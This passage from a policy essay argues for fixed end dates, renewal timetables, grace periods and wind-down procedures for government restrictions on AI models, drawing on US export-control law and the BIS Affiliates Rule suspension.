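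American administrative law has a similar rule. Under 5 U.S.C. 558(c), a licence for a continuing activity doesn't expire while an agency is considering a timely renewal request. Export controls are exempt from that provision, so a company holding an export licence for an AI model would have to rely on the terms of the licence or the order.

If a researcher's approval to use a restricted model expires while a renewal request is pending, access should continue for a short fixed period, perhaps seven days on a 30-day approval. The researcher then doesn't lose an experiment because a reviewer is on holiday, and nobody gets months of extra access by filing a request that the reviewer would refuse. The order should require a complete application, or people will file empty ones to get the extension.

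### The suspended rule on half-owned companies

Sometimes the end date applies to the suspension of a restriction. On 30 September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, an interim final rule that extends the licence requirements for companies on certain restricted lists to any foreign company in which they own at least a 50% stake. The rule adds holdings together, so it also covers a company that is 30% owned by one listed company and 25% owned by another. It was meant to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries.

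BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025. The United States had agreed to this in exchange for China suspending its export restrictions on rare earth minerals, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). In September 2026 the two governments extended their trade agreement to 10 January 2027, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) explains. BIS filed a matching extension on 5 November but did not publish it until 9 November, the last day of the suspension.

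The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) does not assess how much trade had gone through subsidiaries during the year. BIS did not consider the public comments on the original rule and left them for future rulemakings. It relied on an exemption in the export control statute from the usual requirement to consult. Crowell and Moring found no stated reason for the extension, though the dates make the connection to the trade agreement clear.

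Unlike a rule with a sunset clause, which lapses by default, this one returns after 10 January unless BIS acts again, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). This helps American negotiators, who keep the threat of the rule without having to act. Exporters, however, have to keep ownership checks ready for a rule that may never apply. The delay also makes the rule less effective, because the companies it would cut off have had 14 months' notice and can use the time to stock up or change their ownership.

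A suspended restriction should also have an end date. For instance, an order could provide that a restriction suspended for more than six months lapses unless officials publish a fresh assessment. It could also require 30 days' notice before a suspended restriction takes effect again, unless officials find that notice would cause a dangerous rush for access.

### Writing the end into the order

Whoever wants the restriction to continue should have to get it extended. An agency can act quickly but has an interest in defending its first decision. A legislature is more accountable, but it is slow and may tie the renewal to other business, as Congress did when it extended the fentanyl order in spending bills. For a four-month AI restriction, the agency head could decide on a first extension, and anything beyond that should need a legislative vote.

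The agency should publish its evidence before it decides. It can keep the exact test tasks secret and still give the date of the test, the models compared and the conclusion. It should also report how many exemptions it granted and refused, how many cases of misuse it found, and how far the lasting rule has progressed. The 0Y521 control required progress on a lasting rule but no new measurement, and the extension of the Affiliates Rule's suspension came with neither.

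The dates for these steps should be in the original order. The EU's electronics rules put the application 18 months and the decision six months before the end of a 60-month term, or 30% and 10% of it. On a term of 120 days that gives 36 and 12 days:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 60 | The testing body begins to compare the restricted model with the best unrestricted ones |
| 84 | It publishes its findings, and the agency says whether it will seek an extension |
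| 84 to 98 | Developers, researchers and other users comment |
| 108 | The agency publishes its decision and reasons |
| 120 | The restriction ends unless the agency has extended it |

One renewal is enough if the first term is close to the capability lag. Unlimited renewals tend to become automatic. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran every year since. The Act also requires Congress to consider a vote on each emergency every six months, but Congress has mostly ignored this requirement.

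Officials can easily avoid a limit on renewals if they can issue a new order instead, as EU governments did with their 120-day permits. The limit should therefore cover any order that restricts the same model or its derivatives on the same grounds. Officials would still need a way to respond to a new danger, so a second order should be allowed if it rests on evidence they did not have during the first.

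If the restriction ends, the developer could raise usage limits in steps over a week or two, which gives it time to notice problems with any new filter. It should also delete the identity documents it collected only for vetting. If a lasting rule replaces the restriction, existing research approvals should stay valid until they expire. Otherwise every researcher will have to reapply at once to a body that may have only just opened.

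When an exemption ends but the restriction continues, users need time to finish. Two weeks is probably enough for a hosted model. During that time, users should start no new projects, and each user's access should be capped at their usual level, as it is when a restriction begins. Organisations that hold weights should stop using them on the final day and certify in writing that they have deleted them, including backups. Officials can't fully verify deletion, so the developer should keep its list of those holders after the order ends, in case a copy appears later.
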